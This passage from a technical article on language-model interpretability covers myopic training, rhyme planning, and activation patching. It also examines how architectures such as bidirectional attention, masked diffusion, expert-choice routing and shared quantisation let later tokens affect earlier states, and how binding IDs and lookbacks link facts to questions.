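On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could use nothing from earlier positions. Myopic training, which does not train any position to prepare for later ones, therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the Pythia models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but those runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so they measure the gap less cleanly.

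Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a larger gap in some very small models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* reports that models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is not directly comparable to the one in the GPT-2 experiment, which used different data and models, but model size is evidently not the only thing that affects the gap. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well with either kind of training, so simple syntax seems to need no pre-caching, though something else in the stories seems to need it.

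Rofin and colleagues add a third source of seemingly useless features, circuit sharing. Because the model applies the same weights at every position, a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use, even if no later position reads it there. A feature that is irrelevant to the next token is therefore not necessarily a case of pre-caching.

They then tested whether pre-caching explains why probes can predict upcoming tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, they switched off features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later predictions. Features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to linear predictors of upcoming tokens than features that mattered for the next one. So the probes' success comes largely from breadcrumbs, at least over the few tokens the experiment covered. This is compatible with the gap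 in the children's stories, since a pre-cached feature can lower the later loss without encoding a particular upcoming token.

The training task also affects how far ahead the states carry information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on text generated from a formal grammar with models trained to find paths. In the grammar-trained models, the states carried information mostly about the next few tokens. In the path-finding models, they stayed informative much further ahead when the problems were long.

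### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence of planning comes from poems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the choice of "rabbit" using a substitute network that replaces the feed-forward blocks with more interpretable features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

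They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature at each position in turn. Only the intervention at the newline changed the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line changed too. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote about a "peaceful night", but with the "rabbit" feature added it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

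The evidence is strong for these examples but does not show how common the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The others may have involved no planning, or the substitute network may have lacked the right features. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the result as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead. That conclusion is fair, and it does not depend on the second line influencing the newline.

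### Replications in open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same mechanism in 23 models with public weights, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between states from lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single position in a new prompt. Adding it at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in those worst at rhyming. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

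Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fear" in the source and "fright" in the target. They copied a single state from the source to the target, let the model write the second line, and counted how often it rhymed with the source word. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the first line's last word produced these rhymes in the lower layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. The newline effect peaked at 63%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the newline.

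Patching the newline had almost no effect in the other models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Probes could also predict the coming rhyme from the newline in those two models, but their output still depended on the last word instead. The estimates are rough because they rest on five pairs of prompts with 20 continuations each, but the contrast is too large to be sampling error.

Evidence for a plan at the newline is weaker in small models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported a sharp effect at a single position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. In one Gemma example, steering there raised the probability of "around" from about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to 0.46. An effect one step before the word is much weaker evidence of planning than one a whole line earlier. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin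 stated that the newline has no causal effect in these models.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reached the same result over 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines, and concluded that the small models it tested choose the rhyme as they write it. It could test only the directions its tools could find, so a plan in some other form remains possible. One explanation it considers is that planning appears only above a certain size, but size cannot be the full explanation, because the newline effect is present in Gemma 2 9B and absent in Llama 3.1 70B.

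### What patching a planning state tests

In all these experiments, the changed state comes before the measured word. When Ma and Rui record the newline state in the source run, the model has not yet written any of the second line. A successful patch therefore shows that the newline state can influence the words after it. Even a 100% success rate would not be evidence that the rhyme word influenced the newline.

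Changing only a rhyme word that comes after the newline cannot change the model's state at the newline. In the Llama 3.1 70B experiment, the word that differed between the prompts came before the newline, so an effect there was possible. Its absence showed that the model does not rely on the newline to carry information about that word.

Patching a whole newline state also cannot show whether the model has chosen a particular word, because the state may contain only the rhyme sound, copied from the end of the first line. Adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline is a more specific test, since it shows that information about a single word can shape the line leading up to that word.

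### Generated text as a second reading

Each token a model generates adds a new position, whose state can draw on everything before it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the last word and newline of a couplet's first line throughout the second line. These heads matter mostly near the end of the second line, where the rhyme is due. Replacing only these two heads' outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples.

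A model can also revise an interpretation by writing new text, without changing any earlier state. In the sentence "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but its state is the same as in "The old man sat down", because the first three words are the same. The model can compute the correct reading at later positions. If it then writes "here 'man' means to crew a boat", the new "man" comes after "the boats", so its state can reflect the verb meaning.

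The same applies to facts that precede a question, as in the question-last prompt about the red cup and the blue hat. If the model begins its answer by repeating "the cup is red", the repeated "red" comes after the question, so its state, unlike that of the original "red", can encode that this is the requested color. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore let a model process the facts again after the question, though an experiment would have to measure whether this helps.

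Patching the newline state can affect the rhyme directly, when later positions attend to that state, or indirectly, by changing the words generated in between. To isolate the indirect effect, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the ending. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words in between helped set it up.

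Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3. They steered the model towards a new rhyme and gave it either the original second line or one written under steering, each without its last word. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both. Because the steering stayed on, the direct route was open in both cases and could have hidden a small contribution from the second line's words. Removing the first line closes that route, so it is a more sensitive test.

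## Models in which later tokens do reach earlier ones

The proof that later tokens cannot change earlier states requires that the embedding at a position depend only on the token there, that every attention step apply the causal mask, and that no other operation mix positions. The program must also do the same arithmetic at a position regardless of what follows it. Each of these conditions fails in some real models.

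### Attention in both directions

BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, fills in missing words and classifies text. It has no causal mask, so a word's context can include later words, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains. After one layer, every state can depend on the whole text.

Removing the causal mask removes most of the guaranteed zeros. For the John and Mary pair in a causal model with 12 layers, 112 of the 168 cells had to be zero. In a network of the same size without the mask, only the 13 cells for the embeddings of the unchanged tokens must be zero. A patch can also change the output at an earlier position. The top-layer zeros remain, as in a causal model. In the prompt about the red cup and the blue hat, a network without the mask could mark "red" as the requested color even when the question comes last.

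In a prefix language model, the tokens of the input, or prefix, attend to one another in both directions, and the causal mask applies only to the text after the prefix. With a prefix of $P$ tokens, position $i$ can attend to position $j$ whenever $j \le \max(i, P)$. In the toy network with input (2, 4, 6) and a prefix of two tokens, the first position has the value 2 + 3 = 5 after one layer. Changing the second token to 7 raises that value to 6.5, but changing the third token does not affect it.

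The number of zeros therefore depends on where the prefix ends. If the prefix covers the whole John and Mary sentence, 13 of the 112 zeros remain. If it ends at the comma after "store", all 112 remain, because the prompts first differ after the prefix.

Some vision-language models keep the causal mask for text but let the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions. A change in one corner of the image can therefore affect the states of all the image's tokens, although a question placed after the image still cannot affect them. Even if the language model applies the causal mask to image tokens too, a separate image encoder has usually already mixed information from the whole image into each token's embedding.

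| Attention pattern | What differs between the runs | Guaranteed zeros before the first differing token |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Any token | All layers |
| Both directions throughout | Any token | Embeddings only |
| Prefix model | A token inside the prefix | Embeddings only |
| Prefix model | A token after the prefix | All layers |
| Both directions within an image | Text after the image | All layers |
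| Both directions within an image | Part of the image | All layers for text before the image, but none within the image if an encoder has mixed it |

### Masked diffusion models

LLaDA and Dream also lack a causal mask, but they generate text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes how they work. During training, each token is replaced with a mask token with some probability, and the model learns to recover all the missing tokens at once. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of mask tokens after the prompt. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, keeps the most probable predictions, and leaves the other positions masked for later steps. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model.

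The mask tokens are part of the input, so they can influence the prompt's states even though they come later. Park and Jo had to account for this when they edited facts in these models. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", they placed two mask tokens after the prompt, one for each token of the answer, before recording the state at the end of Messi's name. The two runs in a patching pair also need equal numbers of mask tokens. Otherwise, their states could differ even where the prompts are identical.

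Within a single step, the patches guaranteed to have no effect are the same as for BERT. But after each step, the model recomputes every state, including those of the prompt, from the partly filled text. In "The old man the boats", the state at "man" can reflect "the boats" from the first step, and in later steps it can also reflect any explanation the model has written. A top-layer patch at another masked position cannot affect the answer in the same step, but it can change the word the model fills in there, which then affects the next step.

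A patching result from one step may therefore not hold at the next. Park and Jo saw a related problem with their edits, which they had optimised for answers that were still fully masked. The edits worked for single-token answers but did much worse on longer ones, where the model passes through partly filled states. Including those states in the optimisation recovered much of the loss. (Their causal tracing nevertheless located factual recall at a similar place to that in autoregressive models.)

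### Expert-choice routing

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts. A small router scores each token for each expert, and these scores determine which experts process which tokens. Under token-choice routing, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this decision uses only the token's own representation, so it preserves causality.

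Under expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the highest-scoring tokens from a whole sequence or batch, so every expert processes the same number of tokens. Suppose an expert can take two of four tokens, whose scores are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. It takes the first and third. If the last token is replaced with one that scores 0.9, the expert takes the first and fourth, and the third token loses that expert's update. The last token has then changed the state at position 3, even though the mask blocked attention to later tokens at every step.

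Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information this could leak. With $N$ experts, $T$ tokens and an average of $K$ experts per token, each expert chooses $KT/N$ tokens. Counting the possible choices gives, per token and layer,

$$\frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{KT/N} \;>\; K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{K}{N}$$

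bits. For 16 experts and an average of two per token, the right-hand side is $2\log_2 7$, or about 5.6 bits. Nine such layers could leak more than 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits, so in principle the routing could reveal the next token to every position.

That figure is a capacity that real models cannot reach. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, observe that an expert in effect chooses the tokens that score above a cutoff. Given that cutoff in advance, the program could route each token without using later ones, so the choice can leak no more information than the cutoff contains. If the program stores cutoffs in 16 bits, the 144 experts in the nine-layer example can leak at most 2,304 bits in total per group of tokens they choose from. This is 4.5 bits per token for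 groups of 512 tokens and about 0.3 for groups of 8,192.

The training results fit this dependence on group size. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the chunks from which experts chose. The loss was abnormally low with 512-token chunks, about 10% below the loss with chunks of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. They then shuffled tokens across the batch before the selection, so that a token no longer competed mainly with its neighbours. They report in a figure caption that this removed the abnormal drop, but in the main text only that it mitigated the drop. Either way, the model had evidently been using information about nearby later tokens.

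Even with larger chunks, later tokens are not guaranteed to have zero effect on earlier ones, because a single later token can still displace an earlier one. If experts choose tokens from a whole batch, even other prompts can change how a prompt's tokens are processed, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*. A patching experiment would then have to keep the rest of the batch fixed too.

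Two proposals from 2026 still let the amount of computation vary by token, but avoid the leak. Sun and colleagues give each expert a cutoff that is a running average over training batches, and send the expert every token that scores above it. Their 2.4-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for token choice. The first 4,000 training steps still used expert choice, but the finished model routes each token only by its own score. Kilian and colleagues keep token choice and add "null" experts that do nothing, so a token that picks some of them uses less computation. Benchmark scores were best when about half of the choices were null.

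In the finished models, both methods restore the guarantee that patching a later token has zero effect at earlier positions. Token-choice routing can break this guarantee if experts have limited capacity and the program drops the lowest-scoring tokens when an expert is full, because a later token can then take an earlier one's place.

### Scales and sums that depend on the whole input

A model can also have a correct mask and causal routing but use a number computed from the entire input. One example is position scaling. Many models encode position by rotating query and key vectors through an angle that depends on the position. Dynamic NTK scaling, a method for handling texts longer than those in training, adjusts these angles to the current length $\ell$. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the scaling factor as

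$$s(\ell) = \max\left(1,\; \ell / L_0\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the training length. If $L_0$ is 4,096, a prompt of 4,000 tokens has a factor of 1, but adding a 500-token question raises it to about 1.1. A fresh run on the longer prompt then rotates the earlier tokens differently, which changes their attention to one another and hence their states.

Generating from stored keys and values can give a different result from a fresh run. *Jet-Long* (2026) proposes another length-dependent method, which rotates the stored keys to match the new length but does not recompute the old states or values. The paper notes that continuing from the cache is therefore not equivalent to processing the text again.

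Quantisation, which stores activations as low-precision numbers to save time and memory, can make earlier activations depend on the content of later tokens as well as on how many there are. The program divides the activations by a scale, often based on the largest of them, and rounds the results. Suppose the largest activation in a prompt is 1.27 and the scale is 0.01. An activation of 0.54 at an early position stays 0.54. If a token added at the end has an activation of 12.7, the scale becomes 0.1 and the early value is rounded to 0.5.

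In *FLAMIA*, a paper on low-precision attention, Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026) warn that if one maximum sets the scale for the whole tensor, a later token can change every earlier output. A separate scale for each token prevents this. Their own design shares some scales among 32 consecutive tokens, which limits the leak to that block, and they offer slower options that remove the remaining leak. They also found that a model trained with leaking attention had a lower loss when evaluated with the same leak, but did worse with exact causal attention.

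According to *Quantamination* (2026), programs for running language models usually use one scale per token for 8-bit integers, but vLLM's online mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers uses one scale for the whole tensor by default. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), replacing only the other texts in a batch changed GPT-2's classification of a text when they all shared one scale. Running the text alone would remove the influence of the other texts, but its later tokens could still affect its earlier ones through the shared scale.

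Rounding also depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. In single precision, $(1 + 10^8) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors split up a sum differently depending on the size of the input, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the split can vary with both batch size and sequence length. Adding tokens to a prompt can therefore change the last digits of earlier states. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses custom routines that make a token's output identical to the last bit regardless of its position in a batch.

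Position scaling and the order of addition depend on the length of the input, not its words. They normally don't change the zeros when both prompts in a patching pair have the same number of tokens and the same batch shape, but they can matter when an experimenter compares a prompt with and without its question. A shared quantisation scale can make the zeros nonzero even when the prompts are equally long.

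### Mistakes in released code

In some models, a programming error lets later tokens influence earlier ones. Zamba2 and Nemotron-H combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. The program processes the text in chunks and passes each chunk's summary to the next. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mask Is Not the Model* that the PyTorch code for both models added up the summaries along the wrong axis, which let information from later chunks into earlier ones.

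The first chunk was unaffected because it starts from a summary of zeros. In Zamba2, which uses chunks of 256 tokens, changing the token at position 400 altered earlier logits by up to 0.011. In Nemotron-H, which uses chunks of 128 tokens, earlier logits changed by up to 0.74. The effect also appeared in Zamba2 with random weights. Correcting the faulty lines reduced the differences to exactly zero in both models. The error is in the code that runs when faster GPU routines are not installed, and Kim and colleagues did not test the faster routines.

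A similar mistake is possible in any model that pools tokens into blocks. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) describes a design in which each token reads a summary of the previous block. Reading the current block's summary instead would give tokens information from later ones, and the only sign during training might be a lower loss.

### Changing only the last token

Inspecting the mask cannot rule out such leaks. Kim and colleagues inserted 192 faults into eight public models, and checking the masks found none of them. Comparing the states found all of them and identified the right layer each time. Their test needs only two runs:

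1. Take a sequence of tokens and make a copy in which only the last token is different.
2. Run the model on both with caching turned off, and record the states at every layer.
3. At each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs at any position before the last.

In a causal model, all these differences should be zero. Layer by layer, the test computes

$$\Delta_\ell = \max_{i < T} \left| h_i^\ell - \tilde{h}_i^\ell \right|$$

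where $T$ is the length of the sequence, $\tilde{h}$ is the state in the second run, and the maximum also covers the entries of each vector. The first layer with a real difference is where the leak enters. In the four models that Kim and colleagues checked bit by bit, every difference was exactly zero, because both runs did identical arithmetic at the earlier positions.

A small difference at an earlier position can still come from rounding rather than from the later token. To check, Kim and colleagues added noise of increasing size to a later token's embedding. As the noise grew from $10^{-4}$ to 1, the average effect on earlier positions in Zamba2 rose from $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{-3}$. In Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, the effect stayed close to $10^{-5}$ throughout, so they attributed it to rounding. Expert-choice routing may respond in jumps, because nothing changes until a token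 crosses a cutoff. A shared quantisation scale may not change until the last token contains the largest activation. Testing many different last tokens is therefore worthwhile.

Sequence length also matters. Kim and colleagues first tested models on 48 tokens, which would have missed the leak in Zamba2. A test with 257 tokens also showed no leak, because the last token was alone in the second chunk, with no earlier position there to contaminate. The sequence should extend well into a second chunk, and the last token should not be the first in its block.

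When a test finds no differences, it is also necessary to check that the test works. Three Falcon-H1 models initially showed no differences, but as loaded they gave the same output for every input tested. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inserting a deliberate leak into the same loaded model, for example by shifting one layer's output by one position, and confirming that the test detects it.

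The test cannot detect position scaling that depends on sequence length, because both sequences have the same length. To detect it, an experimenter can run a prompt with and without extra text at the end and compare the states at the tokens both runs share. Small differences are normal, since the two runs may add numbers in a different order. The same comparison on a model with fixed position scaling gives a useful baseline.

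## What patching shows when the facts come before the question

When the facts come first, their states are the same whatever question follows. The model therefore has to encode the facts in a form that works for many possible questions, and it can select the relevant fact only at the question or later. Training can favour encodings that suit likely questions, but the model cannot adapt them to the actual question. If two prompts differ only in the question, patching the facts' states from one prompt into the other has no effect. Other patches can show how information about the question reaches the position where the model answers, and what in the facts' states lets the model find the relevant fact.

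### Moving a question into another story

In an early large study, *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on ORION, a collection of 15 tasks. The tasks cover six areas: questions about stories, translation, factual recall, keeping track of quantities, completing repeated letter patterns, and reading Python code. The question can be implied. In the Python task, the facts are variables of different types, and the prompt breaks off where a function needs a circle as its input, so the model has to name the variable that holds one.

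Within a task, every question can be asked about every set of facts, and different questions about the same facts have different one-token answers. The model's answer therefore shows which question it answered and which facts it used. Variengien and Winsor took pairs of prompts that could differ in both the facts and the question. For each pair, they replaced the state at the last position of the target run with the one from the source run, one layer at a time.

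Suppose the source story is about Christopher, a vet in Valencia, and its question asks for the city. The target story is about Michael, an architect in Cusco, and its question asks for his job. In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the results would follow this pattern:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | Story used | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | "architect" | Target | Target |
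| 15 to 16 | "Cusco" | Target | Source |
| After 27 | "Valencia" | Source | Source |

(The paper's written definitions of the outer two ranges swap the source and target answers, but its plot and its description of the results agree with the table.)

The architecture determines the results at the lowest and highest layers. All the prompts in this test ended with the same words, so the embeddings at the last position were identical and patching them could change nothing. A patch at the top layer has to reproduce the source run's answer. The main finding is the answer "Cusco" in the middle layers. Neither unpatched run gives that answer, so the patch can't have just copied a finished answer, and damage alone would be unlikely to produce it so reliably. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave this combined answer as often as it answers ordinary prompts correctly.

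The effect appeared abruptly between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model works out the question in a single layer. They suggest that it does much of this work at the question's positions and attention then carries the result to the last position.

The middle result is easier to interpret because the Cusco story comes before the question. The story's states would be exactly the same if the question had been about the city. After the patch, the upper layers combine a request for the city with the same story states as in an ordinary prompt. Only the positions after the story still reflect the old question about the job.

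Variengien and Winsor compared the patched run with ordinary processing by putting the source question after the target story and running that prompt without a patch. In one set of tests on Pythia-2.8b, the source question asked for the main character's name and the target question asked for the season. After patching, the model gave the name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. The attention heads' direct contributions to the answer were about 11% weaker than in the comparison run, and the feed-forward blocks' contributions were about 5% stronger.

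Redirecting attention alone did much less. When they gave every head the same attention weights over the story as in the ordinary prompt, the name's average probability was only 0.14. They speculate that the feed-forward blocks could still detect the old question and suppressed the new answer. Replacing the whole state removes information about the old question from the last position.

The components behind this division into layers also vary from prompt to prompt. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of the components that contributed most to the answer. Repeating the measurement on the same prompts gave an overlap of 73% to 83%, so measurement noise explains little of the variation. Some heads retrieved the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco.

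### How general the effect is

The full test covered 106 combinations of model and task, all with accuracy above 70% before patching. In 98 of them, the patched model answered the source question from the target story with at least 70% of the probability it normally gives to correct answers. Each score comes from the best layer for that combination, so a high score doesn't show that patching works across a wide range of layers. In Llama 2 70B, the best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task.

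The main exception was the letter-pattern task in large models. The question in this task is the first half of a pair of random strings, and the model has to supply the second half. Variengien and Winsor suggest that this task is so simple for large models that they process the question and retrieve the answer in overlapping layers, which leaves no layer where a patch can separate the two steps.

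Not all of these tasks put the facts first. One story task puts the question before the story, and a factual recall prompt such as "What was the country of Fela Kuti?" gives the relation before the name. The total of 98 is evidence that models often separate the question from the facts at the last position, but does not measure the effect of prompt order.

A separate test mixed the orders by drawing each source and target prompt from one of three templates, two with the question after the story and one with it before. If the templates are drawn independently, two ninths of the pairs have a question-first source and a question-last target. The effect also appeared in this mixture, so a state from one layout could work in the other. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the state encodes the meaning of the question rather than its wording or position in the prompt. But they pooled all the pairs,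 so the result does not show whether the effect was weaker when the orders differed.

The patch also protected a model from misleading text. Each prompt gave a story, then a distractor, then a question about the city where the story takes place. One distractor named a different city in Russian seven times and reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the final state from a single trusted prompt raised it to 97.5%. The distractor came after the story, so it could not have altered the story's states, and the right city was still available in them. A distractor placed before the story could change those states, and replacing the final state would not undo that.

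### Labels that link facts together

The patched question can lead to "Cusco" only if the story's states show which word is the city. When a story has several facts of the same kind, the model must also track which details belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model adds a label, called a binding ID, to the states of each person and the matching country, and that when the question names Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's label.

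In their account, the states for person $e$ and country $a$ in the $k$-th pair have the form

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where the $f$ terms represent the person and the country, and the $b$ terms are the labels. The labels depend on the pair's number but not on who or what is in it. (Each $\Gamma$ here covers the states at all layers.)

This predicts that a country's state from one prompt should work when patched into the same pair in another prompt. Feng and Steinhardt found that it did in LLaMA 30B. Replacing France's state with another country's changed the answer for Alice but not for Bob. They kept the context's other states fixed during the patch, because otherwise the new country could have changed the states after it.

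The label could still be just the word's position. To test this, the researchers changed the positions that attention assigned to the states, without changing the states themselves. Even swapping the two people's positions hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of the person in the question.

They then swapped the labels directly. They calculated the average difference between the second label and the first over 500 samples. Adding this difference to France's state and subtracting it from Thailand's should link Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original sentences, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

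| Change to the states | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging both sets of labels restores the original pairs. This is strong evidence for the account, because a second exchange would not undo damage caused by the first.

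Labels also transferred between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in capitals prompts containing three pairs with ones measured elsewhere. Accuracy was 80% with labels from sentences about favourite foods, 88% with labels from the capitals task itself, and 31% with random vectors, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

These experiments depend on the facts coming before the question. Feng and Steinhardt edited one set of states for the context and then asked about every person in it. They could reuse that set because the model computes the same states for the context whichever question follows.

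A model can also store a link without labels of this kind. A test on movie reviews put answer options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before the review, so the model had to link letters to options before reading it. In Tulu 13B, copying only the states at the end of each option word and the space after it was enough to swap the letters. The copied positions had the same tokens in both prompts, but the letters before them differed. If the model had used separate labels, copying these states should not have swapped the letters. The model instead seems to have stored each letter directly at its option.

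### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from the facts to the answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. They propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind and uses these markers as follows.

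1. While processing the story, the model copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the state at "coffee". These copies act as an address. The same state also has the marker "second drink".
2. At the question, it copies the markers for Carla and the cup again, and these reach the last position as a pointer.
3. The pointer produces a query vector that matches the key vector from the address. Attention brings the marker "second drink" to the last position.
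4. This marker is a new pointer, which matches the state at "coffee" again and brings back the word itself.

They call each match a lookback. This arrangement suits prompts where the question follows the story, because the model can store addresses while processing the story and create the pointer after processing the question.

The main experiments used Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, and 80 pairs of prompts per test. In one test, the source story said that Carla filled a cup with tea and then Bob filled a bottle with water. Both prompts asked about Carla's cup, so the answer was the first drink in the source and the second in the target. Patching the last position between layers 34 and 52 changed the target's answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the target, although "beer" was wrong there and absent from the source. The patched state had transferred the marker "first drink".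 After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea", because the state now contained the word itself.

To find the addresses, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences of the story and kept the question the same. In the run where "beer" was the first drink, they replaced the states at "beer" and "coffee" with the states at the same words from the run where "beer" was the second. The answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38. The states moved to different positions, so the rule that patching between identical prefixes has no effect did not apply. The patched states also could not contain a mark identifying the answer, because the model had computed them before the question.

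An earlier version of the paper reports an experiment that exchanged only part of each state. At the drink tokens, exchanging 14 directions in the 8,192-entry vector was enough, which supports the idea of a compact address.

Another test patched the characters and containers, where the markers originate. With the drinks' states held fixed, this changed the answer to "beer" between layers 20 and 34. When the drinks' states could also change, there was no such effect. The proposed mechanism predicts this null result, because the addresses and the pointer had both changed and still matched. The effect was not guaranteed to be zero, since the patched states differed and could influence the answer.

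In some prompts, the story was followed by a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which lets Bob know what is in Carla's cup. This later sentence cannot change the model's states at the story tokens, so the model has to combine the two afterward. Patching the sentence changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer positions changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch alone changed the answer, but patching both together did, so a heat map made by patching one position at a time would miss this effect. Prakash and colleagues explain the gap as another lookback, in which replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

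The whole-state experiments gave the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3 70B, there were also signs of it in BigToM, an existing set of belief stories, although fewer of the tests were possible there. The markers in BigToM lay in different directions of the state than in the simpler stories, so a method that finds the addresses in one set of stories may not find them in another. This is less encouraging than Feng and Steinhardt's transfer results.

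### Question, pointer or answer

The last position can hold the question at one layer, a pointer at another and the answer at a third, so a successful patch there does not by itself show that the question was transferred. In Variengien and Winsor's story task, a pointer to the first or second item is an unlikely explanation, because the stories introduce the city, the name and the job in varying orders. If the patch had carried a finished answer, the model would have output the source story's city, not the target's.

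*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three ways to retrieve a fact. A positional mechanism uses the position of the group that contains the fact, a lexical mechanism uses the item named in the question, and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. The reflexive mechanism fails if the answer word does not appear in the facts.

A suitable pair of prompts can separate these possibilities:

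- Source prompt: "The cup is red and the hat is blue. What color is the cup? Answer:"
- Target prompt: "The hat is green, the cup is yellow, the bag is red and the coat is black. What color is the coat? Answer:"

After a patch at the last position, each possibility predicts a different result, or a different response to a change in the target:

| What the patched state provides | Predicted answer |
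|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the answer | "black" |
| The place of the requested fact, here the first | "green" |
| The requested item, the cup | "yellow" |
| A pointer to the word "red" | "red", but only if the target contains it |
| The finished answer | "red", even if the target does not contain it |

With only two facts in the target, some of these predictions would be the same. Real states may also carry the information behind more than one prediction, so the model's answers could be a mixture.

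The model's states at the fact tokens cannot depend on the later question, but they can depend on earlier instructions. The belief prompts begin by telling the model to track what each character believes and to answer with the contents of a container. Because these instructions come before the story, they could affect how the model encodes it. An experimenter could test this by running the same story with and without the instructions and comparing the states at matching words, while accounting for the shift in position.

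The results also apply only to the prompt orders tested. If the question about the cup comes before the facts, the state at "red" can already mark that word as the answer. A patch that changes the question to one about the hat would then have to work with facts the model had encoded for a question about the cup. Feng and Steinhardt's method would also need to change, since each question could produce different states for the same facts.

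## The same question asked before and after a list

Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified the fruit in a list of objects on 99.32% of 1,024 prompts, whether the question came before or after the list. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that the model reaches the answer differently in the two orders. When the question comes last, certain attention heads, acting at the end of the prompt, search the list. When the question comes first, the model seems to mark the fruit while it is still processing the list.

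In simplified wording, the two prompts are:

- Question-last order: "Options: bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen. Find the fruit. Answer:"
- Question-first order: "Find the fruit. Options: bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen. Answer:"

### Moving a query vector between prompts

For the main question-last experiment, the source and target prompts ask different questions and have no items in common. For example:

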